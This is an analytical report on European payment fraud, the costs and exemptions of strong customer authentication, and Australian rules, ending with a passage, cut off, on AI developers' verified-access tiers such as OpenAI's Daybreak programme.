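Reports on the European figures give two totals for fraudulent bank transfers in 2024. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025), gives €2.2 billion. The trade publication Payment Expert (2025) gives €2.5 billion and describes this amount as losses.

Both numbers come from the EBA and ECB, but they measure different things. The €2.5 billion is the value of the fraudulent transfers that customers' payment firms sent during the year, up 24%. The €2.2 billion is the losses that payment firms recorded for themselves, their customers and others, up 16%. Losses can be smaller than fraud because firms recover some of the stolen money. A firm may also record a loss in a later year than the fraud, which is probably why recorded card losses (€1.33 billion) were slightly higher than the year's card fraud (€1.29 billion).

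EBA (2025), the press release that accompanied the figures, gave the total value of fraud but gave losses only for transfers and cards, which may be why the two were confused. A similar confusion occurred in Ireland. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) described that sum as money lost in 2025. EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) put the value of fraudulent payments at €179 million and losses at €112.7 million, of which customers bore €84 million.

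The value of fraudulent payments is a better measure of whether a safeguard prevents fraud than losses are, because losses also depend on how much money firms recover afterwards. Losses better reflect the harm to victims.

### Payers who approve the fraud themselves

Suppose a man phones a bank customer, claims to work for her bank and says thieves are emptying her account. He asks her to move her savings to a "safe" account, which is his own. She logs in, enters the account number he gives her and approves the transfer with her fingerprint.

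The authentication works as intended. The phone and the fingerprint belong to the account holder. The approval is valid only for one amount and one recipient, but she entered both herself, so this limit doesn't protect her. SCA correctly establishes that she is approving the payment. But she is mistaken about who owns the other account and why she is sending the money, and authenticating her with the phone and fingerprint doesn't test either belief.

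Regulators call this manipulation of the payer, or authorised push payment fraud. It accounted for 65% of the value of transfer fraud in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Combined with the growth in transfer fraud, these shares imply that manipulation rose by roughly €0.5 billion in a year, while all payment fraud rose by €0.6 billion. Other transfer fraud fell slightly. Manipulation remains much less common with cards, where it made up about 9% of the value of remote fraud in 2024. Most remote card fraud still involves stolen card details.

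The EBA's 2024 opinion describes two related methods that do involve getting around the check. A criminal may steal a customer's login details, enter a payment himself and then talk her into approving it. Payment firms often report this as manipulation of the payer, so the 74% probably includes some payments that a criminal entered. Or he may use the stolen details to register his own phone as her second factor and then approve payments without her. Stricter rules for registering a new phone could prevent this second method.

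As strong customer authentication (SCA) spreads, a larger share of the remaining fraud will have passed it. According to RegAlert (2026), one national central bank found that 89% of fraudulent electronic payments had gone through secure authentication. That figure is not the check's failure rate, because if SCA covered every payment and stopped every theft that used stolen card details, 100% of the remaining fraud would be authenticated.

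The EBA believes that criminals turned to manipulation because SCA had made stolen credentials less useful. That is plausible, but the European totals can't confirm it, because this kind of fraud might have grown anyway. Instant transfers, which arrive within ten seconds and are hard to recover, may have made it more attractive, and social networks help criminals find and study victims. An Irish survey figure suggests that compulsory authentication didn't make fraud rarer overall. In 2025, more than one in ten people in Ireland said that they had fallen victim to fraud, up from 3.9% six years earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026).

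The mandate's value depends heavily on whether criminals switched from card fraud to transfer fraud. In 2024, the average fraudulent transfer was worth 28 times the average fraudulent card payment. If criminals committed one extra transfer fraud for every 28 card frauds prevented, the saving would disappear.

The mandate may also have made it harder for some victims to get their money back. The EBA found that payment firms in some countries treated every payment made with SCA as authorised by the customer, even when a criminal had deceived her, and therefore refused refunds. The EBA considers this a possible reason customers bear such a large share of transfer losses.

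Preventing manipulation requires a check on the recipient or on the circumstances of the payment. Since 9 October 2025, euro-area payment firms have had to offer verification of payee, which compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. In the example, a warning that the "safe" account belongs to a stranger might make her hang up. But the check might fail if the caller has prepared her for the warning or given her the account holder's real name. The European figures for 2024 predate the requirement, so they can't show how often the check works.

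## How many legitimate purchases did the checks cost?

Nobody has a reliable count of the legitimate purchases that strong customer authentication (SCA) prevented in Europe. In 2021, roughly a quarter of payments that went to a challenge failed, but many of those buyers probably tried again or paid another way. Estimates of the change in completed sales are much smaller, mostly between 1% and 7%. Even a loss of that size could have cost merchants more than the fraud the checks prevented, depending on their profit margins.

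### What counts as a lost purchase

An online payment can fail at the check for four reasons:

- Technical failure: the code never arrives, or the bank's page breaks on a phone.
- Refusal by the bank: the issuer declines the payment although the buyer owns the card and has the money.
- Abandonment: the buyer gives up at the challenge.
- Fraud correctly stopped: the person paying is a thief who can't pass the challenge.

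Technical failures, mistaken refusals and abandonment harm legitimate buyers. Most published failure rates combine these with blocked fraud, which is the purpose of the check. The categories also overlap. For example, when a buyer leaves because her verification code hasn't arrived, the merchant sees an abandoned purchase, but the cause was technical.

Forter's *PSD2* (2026) provides one of the few breakdowns of why payments fail. Forter sells merchants tools for avoiding unnecessary challenges. Among failed payments in its network, 27.8% failed because the bank refused to waive the check, 15.6% because the bank refused for another reason, 12.6% because the buyer gave up, and 11.5% for technical reasons. About a third have no stated cause. If these shares are typical, banks' decisions and systems cause more failed payments than buyers giving up.

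Counting attempts instead of buyers inflates the loss. Suppose 100 buyers meet a challenge and 25 of them fail. Twenty try again, and 15 of those succeed. That makes 120 attempts and 30 failures, a failure rate of 25%, but only 10 buyers are still without their purchase. If four of those 10 then pay with PayPal and one of the other six was a thief, the shop has lost five legitimate sales out of 100 because of the check.

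### Spending per card in Italy

Ardizzi avoided the problem of retries by looking at what cardholders actually spent. His data cover 58 Italian payment firms between 2011 and 2016, when 3-D Secure was spreading at different speeds in different firms and SCA was not yet compulsory. In simplified form, his equation is

log(spending*ᵢₜ*) = α₀ + α₁ · secure*ᵢₜ* + controls + *uᵢ* + ε*ᵢₜ*

Spending is the value of online purchases in half-year *t* per credit card that firm *i* had issued. "Secure" is the share, from 0 to 1, of transactions that buyers authenticated through 3-D Secure. The firm effect *uᵢ* works as in Cologgi's equation, and the controls include time effects.

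The estimate of α₁ was −0.340, or −0.346 with a fuller set of controls. One percentage point is 0.01 on this scale, so the change in spending that goes with one more point of 3-D Secure is

e^(−0.340 × 0.01) − 1 ≈ −0.34%

Each extra percentage point of 3-D Secure use was associated with about 0.3% less online spending per credit card. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.13% to 0.55%. Versions of the model that accounted for earlier spending gave coefficients between −0.34 and −0.46. The share of credit cards used online also fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each extra point of 3-D Secure use, so some people may have stopped using those cards online.

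If the same relationship had held under the mandate, the rise in authenticated payments in Italy from 11% to 47% between late 2019 and late 2021 would have reduced spending by about 12%. That would be a very large loss, but there are good reasons not to assume the relationship held.

Spending on one firm's credit cards can fall without any shop losing a sale, because the buyer may use a different card. Ardizzi looked for a shift to prepaid cards, which he presumed had mostly not yet adopted 3-D Secure in 2011 to 2014. Firms with more 3-D Secure on their credit cards did have more online spending per prepaid card. This result was statistically significant only in the fixed-effects models, but a diagnostic test suggested that the alternative model was unsuitable for this question. The result is weak evidence that some of the missing credit card spending moved to prepaid cards.

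The equation can also produce a negative coefficient when 3-D Secure has not reduced spending. Suppose a firm's cardholders spend €60 on sites without 3-D Secure and €40 on sites with it. If a foreign site without 3-D Secure then goes out of fashion and the €60 drops to €50, the share of 3-D Secure rises from 40% to 44% while total spending falls by 10%.

The data also had gaps. Banks reported their use of 3-D Secure only from 2014, while card companies reported theirs from 2011, and Ardizzi couldn't separate fixed passwords from one-time codes or phones from computers. All the data predate the version of 3-D Secure that can skip the challenge. As a central bank economist, Ardizzi had no product to sell. The study is good evidence that authentication reduced the use of the affected cards, but much weaker evidence of how many purchases were lost.

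### Microsoft's tests

Microsoft came closest to running an experiment. From September 2019, it sent a small, randomly chosen percentage of its European customers' Visa and Mastercard payments on its websites and Xbox consoles through 3-D Secure, without asking for exemptions. About a year later, Jordaan reported in *Microsoft SCA Testing Results* that challenge success rates were "low to very low", many customers gave up, and even successful challenges took a long time, especially on the console.

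Many banks were not ready for SCA. According to Pinsent Masons' *E-commerce transactions stall when customers asked to authenticate*, issuers in Spain, Portugal, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Latvia had not yet enabled it. Visa and Mastercard often authenticated buyers in the banks' place, and banks approved fewer of those payments. Approval rates were higher when buyers passed a challenge.

The random selection would allow a direct measure of lost sales, but Jordaan's observations are about how the challenges went. He said openly that he wanted to support the case for delaying enforcement.

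In September 2022, after enforcement had begun, he gave more figures to a group that develops technical standards for web payments. The table is based on the minutes, W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2022).

| Microsoft's payments | Rate |
|---|---|
| First attempts that succeeded, web | 75% |
| First attempts that succeeded, Xbox | 67% |
| Web payments challenged, EU | 68% |
| Web payments challenged, UK | 28% |
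| Abandonment on the web, EU and UK | 12% |

The minutes swap the 75% and 67% figures between devices, but they also record that a quarter of web payments failed at the first attempt, which fits only the order shown here.

Buyers in the UK passed challenges about as often as buyers in France. The UK did better overall because its banks accepted or declined most payments without a challenge and challenged only the doubtful ones, an approach the British regulator supported. If a fifth of challenges fail, a country that challenges 68% of payments loses 13.6% of them on the first attempt, while one that challenges 28% loses 5.6%.

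Microsoft estimated lost sales by comparing the trend in card payments with the trend in PayPal payments. It concluded that SCA had reduced completed purchases by 2% to 4%, and Jordaan added that the loss had "settled down a bit" since. Banks approved more of the authenticated payments, but not enough to make up for the buyers who failed authentication.

This estimate is more useful than a failure rate because it accounts for retries, but it probably still overstates lost sales. Microsoft's PayPal volume rose because of the new rules, and when a customer fails with a card and then pays through PayPal, cards look worse in the comparison even though Microsoft keeps the sale. Microsoft also hadn't built support for exemptions, so its customers faced more challenges than necessary.

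At the same meeting, the payment company Adyen said that drop-off at the usual challenge was 5% to 9%. Adyen was testing a replacement with Airbnb, so it had an interest in showing that the existing method was poor, yet its figure was well below most of the failure rates that merchants' representatives were quoting.

When asked whether the people who failed authentication were fraudsters, Jordaan replied that they were mostly customers who couldn't get through. Fraud rates support his answer. In Italy, fraud made up 0.179% of the value of remote payments before the mandate took hold. If thieves attempted ten times as much fraud as they completed, that would still be less than 2% of payments, while about 25% of first attempts failed. Banks do challenge riskier payments more often, but that could hardly account for the difference.

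### The forecasts

The best-known forecast appeared about three months before the original September 2019 deadline. In Stripe's *SCA study forecasts €57 billion loss in economic activity in Europe*, the firm 451 Research predicted a €57 billion loss in the first year, which Forter puts at roughly a tenth of Europe's online sales at the time. The researchers surveyed 500 payment professionals and 1,000 consumers in five countries. None of the respondents had yet experienced the mandate, so they could report only their readiness and general habits. Stripe paid for the study and was building software to help merchants comply.

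CMSPI, a consultancy that works only for merchants, gave an estimate almost twice as high. Rolfe's *Research note* reports that CMSPI estimated €108 billion of online sales were at risk in 2021, excluding the UK. According to The Paypers' *SCA for PSD2 could cost merchants more than EUR 100 bln*, the calculation started from tests in which 35% of payments through the new version of 3-D Secure failed. Online card payments totaled €320.9 billion in 2019, and €108 billion is about 34% of that. CMSPI therefore assumed that nearly every online card payment would go through the check and that banks would handle it no better than in early tests.

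CMSPI went on publishing estimates during 2021, and The Paypers reported them.

| Estimate | Failure rate | Sales "at risk" over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 forecast | 35% | €108 billion |
| June 2021 | 25% | €76 billion |
| July 2021 | 24% | €75 billion |
| August 2021 | 26% | €82 billion |
| September 2021 | 29% | €90 billion |

Other sources suggest the failure rates themselves were realistic. EMA's *Study on the application and impact of Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2022), a submission by the trade body for non-bank payment firms, cites Mastercard data for the first half of 2021 in which about 22% of card payments in browsers and up to 53% of those in apps failed to complete the bank's check.

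The amounts in the last column are much harder to defend. Dividing each one by its failure rate gives between €304 billion and €315 billion, close to the value of all online card payments. But The Paypers describes the failure rate as applying to transactions that banks challenged, and banks challenged only some online card payments. EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021) found that in April 2021, SCA applied to an average of 29% of online card payments according to issuers and 51% according to acquirers. Applying those shares reduces August's €82 billion to between €24 billion and €42 billion.

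Some of these payments would have failed anyway. EuroCommerce's *Measuring the impact on Strong Customer Authentication in Europe* (2021), a letter from retail associations to the regulator, puts the failure rate before SCA at 2% to 5%. Subtracting those failures leaves roughly €19 billion to €39 billion. In Stripe's survey, 52% of shoppers who abandoned a purchase completed it with a competitor. Subtracting those sales as well leaves about €9 billion to €19 billion. That range still includes failed payments by thieves and by buyers who then succeeded on a second try at the same shop or switched to PayPal.

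There are also reasons to adjust upwards. A buyer whose bank can't reach her will fail at a competitor's checkout too if she uses the same card, whereas half of shoppers who abandon a badly designed shop may buy from a competitor. Forter finds that abandonment is 8 to 15 percentage points higher for purchases above €100, so the share of money lost is probably larger than the share of purchases lost.

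Banks were mistakenly refusing legitimate buyers before SCA, so the mandate didn't create this harm. CMSPI estimated that these refusals already cost European retailers more than €20 billion a year. According to Payments Industry Intelligence's *EU failure average of 26% leads to e-commerce losses of €82 billion*, mistaken refusals made up 20% of the payments that failed after a payment request.

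The retail associations complained that national authorities were checking whether firms complied with SCA, not whether it worked as intended. The complaint was fair, because the EBA report counts the cards, buyers and merchants that were ready for SCA and tracks fraud, but has no figure for legitimate purchases that failed. Almost all estimates of lost sales therefore come from people with a reason to want a high number.

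### Did failures fall as people got used to the checks?

Failures fell, though not steadily, while banks were still installing the new systems. In CMSPI's data, the failure rate dropped from 35% in August 2020 to 31% in early 2021 and 24% in July 2021, then rose to 29% by September.

Two years later, the European Commission reviewed the law, which it had itself proposed. In its *Report on the review of Directive 2015/2366/EU* (2023), it judged that most users had become familiar with SCA, and it kept the requirement. The report cites a contractor's estimate that SCA cost more than €5 billion to introduce and reduces fraud by almost €1 billion a year. On those figures, SCA would take more than five years to pay for itself, not counting lost sales.

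Online shopping kept growing. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023) cites central bank surveys in which online payments rose from 6% of everyday euro area payments in 2019 to 17% in 2022. Cards' share of online payments fell three percentage points, to 51%. These figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse on the scale of CMSPI's forecast, but a loss of a few percent would not show up in them because the pandemic moved so much shopping online.

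More recent figures come from companies that sell fraud prevention. Ravelin's *3D Secure, SCA & Global Payment Regulation Map* reports that 75% of challenges in Europe succeeded between January and July 2025, and that 62% of payments went through 3-D Secure without a challenge. A quarter of challenges therefore failed, about the same as CMSPI's rate in mid-2021. Ravelin found that challenge success had hardly changed from the previous year and that fewer payments were skipping the challenge.

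Forter looked only at customers it had already judged trustworthy, so its figures exclude most of the fraud that the checks correctly stopped. In its data from June 2026, about one in six of roughly 723,000 challenged payments failed.

| Country | Trusted customers who failed or gave up |
|---|---|
| Austria | 25.5% |
| Germany | 24.5% |
| Italy | 21.8% |
| Spain | 20.0% |
| France | 16.2% |
| UK | 6.9% |

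In Italy, the rate was 20.2% at Intesa Sanpaolo, 21.6% at UniCredit and 25.5% for Postepay, the post office's payment cards. CMSPI had put Italy's rate at 29% in June 2021 and 37% that September. Some of the apparent improvement must come from Forter excluding suspicious customers, and Forter and CMSPI also serve different merchants. Together with Ravelin's figures, this suggests that most of the adaptation happened early and that challenges in much of Europe have not become much easier to pass since 2021.

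The UK's rate shows that checks need not fail as often as they do in Germany. Forter credits British banks with using their longer transition to build challenges that open directly in the bank's app, while many German and Italian banks still send buyers to a separate web page that may break on a phone. Across the large issuers in its data, trusted customers failed 7 to 12 percentage points more often on phones than on computers. Habit may matter too. Stripe's *The conversion paradox* suggests that French buyers cope well with challenges because France adopted chip-and-PIN cards years before many other countries.

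The sources disagree about whether retrying helps after a failure. Forter claims that it rarely does, because the buyer just goes through the same broken process again. Microsoft found that second attempts succeeded more often than first ones. This matters a lot, because a buyer who fixes the failure a minute later loses very little.

Forter's success stories suggest that most buyers who fail a check come back in some way. One clothing retailer went from exempting 2.5% of its eligible payments to 93%, and its completion rate rose by only 1.7%. A travel company that cut challenges from 100% of payments to 7% gained 7%. If a fifth of challenged buyers were lost for good, removing nearly all the challenges should have raised sales by far more. Forter picked these cases for its marketing, and the travel company changed its fraud screening at the same time, so the true gains from fewer challenges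 may be even smaller.

### Avoided fraud and lost sales in Italy

Italy has the best fraud data, so it is the natural place to compare the two sides. The calculation below is for 2021 and rests on four assumptions:

1. SCA caused the whole fall in the fraud rate that Cologgi measured, and so prevented about €51 million of fraud that year.
2. Without the mandate, 11% of remote payments would still have had SCA, as in late 2019. The actual shares were 39% and 47% in the two halves of 2021, so the mandate added SCA to about €21.7 billion of payments.
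3. That sum is also the value of the extra purchases that met a challenge. It is slightly too low, because it leaves out those that failed.
4. A merchant that loses a sale keeps the goods, and loses only its margin, here either 10% or 30% of the price.

The lost margin is then

€21.7 billion × failure rate × (1 − share recovered) × margin

"Recovered" covers buyers who try again, pay another way or buy from another shop. The low case takes its failure rate from the bottom of Adyen's range, and the middle case uses roughly Forter's European average. The high case combines Forter's Italian failure rate with the 52% from Stripe's survey. The recovery shares in the low and middle cases are guesses.

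| Case | Failure rate | Recovered | Lost sales | Lost margin at 10% | Lost margin at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 80% | €0.2 billion | €22 million | €65 million |
| Middle | 16% | 75% | €0.9 billion | €87 million | €260 million |
| High | 22% | 52% | €2.3 billion | €229 million | €687 million |

In the middle case, 4% of challenged sales are lost. That is in line with Microsoft's estimate of a 2% to 4% loss across all card purchases, which is about 3% to 6% of challenged purchases if banks challenge 68% of them all.

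Lost margin exceeds the €51 million of avoided fraud in every case except the low one with a 10% margin. Merchants break even if they permanently lose 2.3% of challenged sales at a 10% margin, or 0.8% at 30%. If SCA caused only half of the fall in fraud, both thresholds halve. The checks therefore seem more likely than not to have cost Italian merchants more in 2021 than the value of the fraud they stopped, but nobody has measured the permanent loss well enough to be sure.

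The time buyers spent on the extra challenges should also count as a cost. If the average purchase was €60, there were about 360 million extra challenges. At 30 seconds each, with buyers' time valued at €10 an hour, that time was worth about €30 million. Rolfe reports that successful authentications in early tests could take more than a minute. At one minute each, the time alone would be worth more than the avoided fraud.

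The comparison also leaves out some benefits. A fraud does more harm than the loss of the sum stolen, because someone has to dispute the charge, replace the card and deal with the worry. Fraud might also have grown without the mandate, in which case SCA prevented more than €51 million. Costs in 2021 were probably unusually high because banks were still fixing their systems, while the protection continues every year.

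### Buyers who could not pass at all

Failure rates include only people who try to pay. A cardholder without a smartphone whose bank offers authentication only through an app may fail once or twice, stop shopping online, and no longer appear in the figures.

Consumers and payment firms told the European Commission that smartphone-based authentication had excluded some groups from paying online and even from seeing their accounts. The Commission's review mentions that people with disabilities and older people are among those who have difficulty with SCA. The EMA also says that SCA made it harder for payment firms to serve vulnerable customers and those with few digital skills or devices.

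None of these sources gives a number for lost legitimate purchases. The closest figure is the EBA's finding that 82% of payment users had enrolled in an SCA method by April 2021. The EBA understood that many of the other 18% hadn't bought anything online in the past year, so that figure doesn't measure how many people were excluded. Enrolment doesn't guarantee access either. Forter describes families who share a card, where the bank's request goes to a phone that isn't the buyer's.

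Small shops also had trouble. In Stripe's 2019 survey, three in five businesses with fewer than 100 employees didn't know about SCA, didn't expect to be ready for the deadline or weren't sure when they would be. According to the EMA, the firms that connect merchants to the card system served the largest retailers first, which left smaller ones waiting for a compliant checkout. Some of the sales small shops lost presumably went to large retailers, and those losses would hardly show up in national totals.

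In 2023 the European Commission proposed requiring payment firms to offer ways to authenticate that suit all their customers, including those without a smartphone. EU lawmakers agreed on the final texts of the new payment rules in April 2026, and Forter expects most of the rules to apply during 2027 and 2028.

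## How do payment rules let low-risk purchases skip the check?

European law requires strong customer authentication (SCA) for online payments by default, but lets payment firms skip it in listed cases. Most of these exemptions depend on features of the payment, such as its size or recipient. The exemption that firms use most for online card purchases also depends on the firm's fraud record. The less fraud a firm has had, the larger the payments it may let through without SCA.

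The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the exemptions. They are all optional, so a bank can still require the check for a payment that qualifies. In Forter's data, banks' refusals to waive the check caused more than a quarter of the failed payments.

### Exemptions that depend on the payment

Online payments of up to €30 can go through without SCA. To stop a thief from making endless small purchases, the bank must also apply one of two limits, both of which restart after each check. Either the buyer's earlier payments since the last check total no more than €100, or there have been no more than five of them. Read literally, this lets someone buying €5 songs make 21 purchases in a row under the €100 limit but only six under the other. For €30 purchases, the numbers are four and six. A thief with a stolen card could take at most €130 under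 the first limit or €180 under the second before facing a check.

Recurring payments qualify if the amount and the recipient stay the same. A customer who subscribes to a €10 streaming service has to authenticate only when she signs up or changes the arrangement. An electricity bill that varies from month to month doesn't qualify, but the supplier can collect it as a merchant-initiated payment, which falls outside the SCA requirement because the customer doesn't start it. She still has to authenticate when she agrees to these payments.

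A customer can also ask her bank to put a shop on a list of trusted beneficiaries. She has to pass SCA to create or change the list, but later payments to the shop can skip SCA, whatever their size.

Companies can skip SCA when they pay through dedicated systems that consumers can't use, such as software that pays hundreds of suppliers in one batch. The national authority must first be satisfied that the system is at least as secure as the law requires. A separate exemption covers transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank.

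### Transaction risk analysis

The remaining exemption, transaction risk analysis, lets a firm skip SCA for a payment it judges low-risk. The firm has to score each payment in real time, using the customer's spending history and, where available, the locations of payer and recipient. It can't use the exemption if it finds malware, a known fraud pattern, unusual spending, an unusual device or location, or a recipient in a high-risk place.

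A good score isn't enough, because the firm's overall fraud rate also has to be low. The maximum payment it can exempt depends on that rate:

| Payments up to | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Above €500, no firm can use this exemption. The firm calculates its rate over 90 days, separately for cards and transfers:

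fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments

Both figures include payments with SCA and payments under any exemption. Fraud counts even if the firm later recovers the money, so a firm can improve its rate only by preventing fraud. Auditors check the figures every year because a firm has a reason to understate them.

Suppose an acquirer, the merchant's bank, handles €200 million of online card payments every quarter.

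| Quarter | Fraud | Fraud rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100,000 | 0.050% | It can exempt payments up to €250. |
| 2 | €150,000 | 0.075% | It keeps the €250 limit but must immediately tell its regulator how it will bring the rate down. |
| 3 | €140,000 | 0.070% | After two quarters above 0.06%, its limit drops to €100. |
| 4 | €110,000 | 0.055% | After one quarter back under 0.06%, it can return to €250 once it has notified the regulator and shown evidence. |

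To exempt payments up to €500, the acquirer would have to keep fraud to €20,000 a quarter, a fifth of its best result here.

An average European firm is far from that. The EEA's 2024 fraud rate for remote card payments, 0.091%, was low enough only for the €100 band. In Italy, the 2019 average of 0.179% for cards and e-money would have ruled out the exemption, while the 2021 average of 0.105% would have allowed it up to €100. These comparisons are rough because the averages include payments outside the SCA rules, which firms exclude from their own calculations.

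The limit applies to the fraud rate across all of the firm's payments, not just the exempted ones. If an acquirer authenticates 80% of its payments by value, with a fraud rate of 0.04% on those, the exempted 20% could have a fraud rate of 0.14% and the overall rate would still be 0.06%. So besides stopping fraud directly, authentication lowers the overall rate that determines how many other payments can skip the check.

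### Who pays when a firm skips the check

The EBA and ECB note that a payment firm that skips SCA takes on liability for any unauthorised payment. PSD2 protects the customer from the loss unless the customer acted fraudulently. Between the two banks, the loss generally falls on the issuer if it waived the check on its own initiative, and on the acquirer's side if the acquirer asked for the exemption. The acquirer normally passes the loss on to the merchant, who therefore gives up the protection that a successful 3-D Secure check would have provided.

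Merchants and issuers have very different reasons to take that risk. Suppose the merchant earns a €16 margin on an €80 order and the issuer earns a 24-cent fee. Suppose also that a challenge stops every thief but permanently loses 4% of legitimate sales.

- For the merchant, a challenge costs 4% of €16, or 64 cents. Skipping it risks goods that cost €64. The merchant gains from skipping if the chance of fraud is below 1%.
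- For the issuer, a challenge costs 4% of 24 cents, or about 1 cent. Skipping it at its own risk could cost the full €80. The issuer gains only if the chance of fraud is below about 0.012%, or one in 8,000.

If each followed its own calculation, this merchant would skip the check on almost every order and this issuer would skip it on almost none. This helps explain why issuers rarely offer exemptions on their own initiative. It doesn't explain why they also reject exemptions that the merchant's side would pay for, though the work of handling disputes may be part of the reason.

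A customer can be better off when a firm skips the check, because a bank that never asked her to authenticate can't cite authentication as a reason to refuse a refund.

### Are exempted payments riskier?

Cologgi tested the exemptions with the same method he used for SCA, estimating how much total fraud rises when a bank's exempted payments grow by 1%.

| Remote payments | Exempted | With SCA |
|---|---|---|
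| Cards, domestic | 0.066 | 0.127 |
| Cards, to other EEA countries | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Cards, outside the EEA | 0.048 | 0.154 |
| E-money, domestic | 0.034 | 0.051 |

Cologgi concluded that the exemptions do not increase the risk of fraud.

The estimates are too imprecise to show that exempted payments are safer. Given the standard errors, the exempted figure for domestic cards could be anywhere from 0.16 below the authenticated one to 0.04 above it. The order for domestic e-money reversed when Cologgi counted payments instead of adding up their value.

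The small number of exempted payments is a more serious problem. A small group of payments gets a low elasticity even if it is as risky as the rest, as with Cologgi's main result. Exempted payments grew from 3% to 24% of the value of remote card payments without SCA during his study. If the overall share without SCA (53%) also applies to cards, exempted payments made up about 13% of remote card payments by late 2021, and authenticated payments made up 47%. With equal fraud rates, the elasticity for exempted payments would have been about 0.27 times the authenticated one, but it was 0.52 times. Adjusted for size, exempted card payments look about twice as risky as authenticated ones, the opposite of Cologgi's conclusion. Because the original estimates are imprecise, this result is better evidence against his conclusion than for the opposite one.

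Firms exempt payments because they look safe, so the result is relevant to how well firms choose them. It can't show that the check would have been useless on those payments, or that firms could safely exempt many more.

### Fraud under each exemption

Europe-wide figures separate the exemptions, which Cologgi had to combine. The EBA and ECB report these fraud rates for remote card payments without SCA:

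| Reason for skipping SCA | Late 2022 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | 0.09% | 0.11% |
| Trusted beneficiary | 0.19% | 0.02% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Secure corporate process | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Transaction risk analysis | 0.11% | 0.08% |
| Merchant-initiated | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Other, mostly reported as outside the rules | 0.14% | 0.16% |

Payments exempted through transaction risk analysis have a slightly lower fraud rate than the 0.091% average for remote card payments, while exempted low-value and recurring payments have somewhat higher rates. Most of the exemptions look worse in the EBA and ECB's comparison because it uses the 0.033% average for all card payments. That average includes purchases in shops, where fraud is much rarer.

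The transaction risk analysis exemption accounted for about 29% of remote card payments made without strong customer authentication (SCA) in 2024. The fraud rate on these payments was close to average, even though firms are supposed to use the exemption only for payments that look safe. Firms may be poor at spotting risk, or they may choose well but lose most of the advantage because they skip a check that would have stopped some of the fraud. For e-money, the fraud rate under this exemption was 0.142%, about seven times the average for remote e-money payments.

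Criminals may also be targeting the exemptions. The EBA warned in December 2025 that new types of fraud often target exempted payments. The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, which is below the €100 limit for transaction risk analysis but above the €30 limit for low-value payments. That average is weak evidence of targeting, since ordinary online purchases are often a similar size.

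If a criminal tricks a customer into adding his account to her trusted-beneficiary list, one successful check can lead to many unchecked payments. Bank transfers under the trusted-beneficiary exemption had a fraud rate of about 0.004% in 2024, roughly four times the average for all transfers. The figures don't show how the criminals got onto the lists, or whether they used a listed account at all. For cards, the fraud rate under the same exemption fell by about 90% in two years. The EBA and ECB don't explain the fall, and they advise caution about trends over such a short period.

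Payments that firms classify as outside the SCA rules had more fraud in late 2024 than those under any exemption. They made up 26% of remote card payments without SCA that year, a share the EBA and ECB consider high enough to warrant investigation. If firms are misclassifying ordinary purchases, those purchases skip the check without meeting the conditions for any exemption.

### Australia's rule

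In Australia, by contrast, a framework that the industry body AusPayNet introduced in July 2019 did not require merchants to authenticate online card payments unless they had a poor fraud record. The framework originally required authentication once a merchant's fraud exceeded both A$50,000 and 0.2% of its online card sales in two consecutive quarters.

A shop with quarterly sales of A$30 million and fraud of A$75,000 has a fraud rate of 0.25%. After two such quarters, it would have to start authenticating buyers. A shop with sales of A$10 million and fraud of A$30,000 has a higher rate, 0.3%, but it would stay exempt because its fraud is below A$50,000.

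In Europe, both shops would have to authenticate buyers from the start. The exemption for transaction risk analysis depends on the payment firm's fraud rate, not the shop's, so a careful shop can lose it because its acquirer also serves careless ones. The Australian rule gives each large merchant a direct reason to prevent fraud and spares buyers at low-fraud shops from compulsory checks. But thieves can exploit a badly protected shop for six months before the duty applies, or spread their purchases over shops too small to reach the threshold.

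### The new European regulation

The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Differences in how countries apply PSD2 have encouraged firms to base themselves where the rules suit them best, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final compromise text. The share of card fraud losses borne by customers also varied by country in 2024, from as little as 12% to more than 87%, and the EBA and ECB list differing liability rules among the possible reasons.

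The compromise text also extends liability to technical service providers, such as companies that run payment gateways for online shops. A provider that fails to support SCA would have to pay for direct financial damage, up to the amount of the payment.

None of this is law yet. Member states' ambassadors approved the deal in April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026), and the European Parliament's economic committee approved it in May. The Council adopted its formal position on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). At that point, the regulation still needed a second-reading vote in Parliament, signature and publication. The committee's chair had said she would recommend accepting the Council's text without amendments.

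Until the new rules apply, firms keep using the existing exemptions and fraud-rate bands. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal left the details of the exemptions to new technical standards that the EBA would draft, so the bands could still change after the regulation becomes law.

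## How do AI developers' access tiers compare?

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer access with fewer blocks to people who first prove who they are and describe their work, and both keep their most permissive settings for organisations. These users have to do more than shoppers, whose banks may skip a check without their knowing when a purchase looks safe. The two companies' computer security programmes are now detailed enough to compare closely, while access for biologists is at an earlier stage.

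### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began piloting its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company decided to consider the user's identity because the text of a dual-use request doesn't reveal its purpose. In April it began expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog.

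The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels above ordinary use. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware or testing a patch, and reduces refusals on some of OpenAI's general-purpose models. Daybreak Red is for offensive work, such as penetration testing. It reduces refusals on more models and gives access to some models built for security work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber, another security model, requires separate approval.

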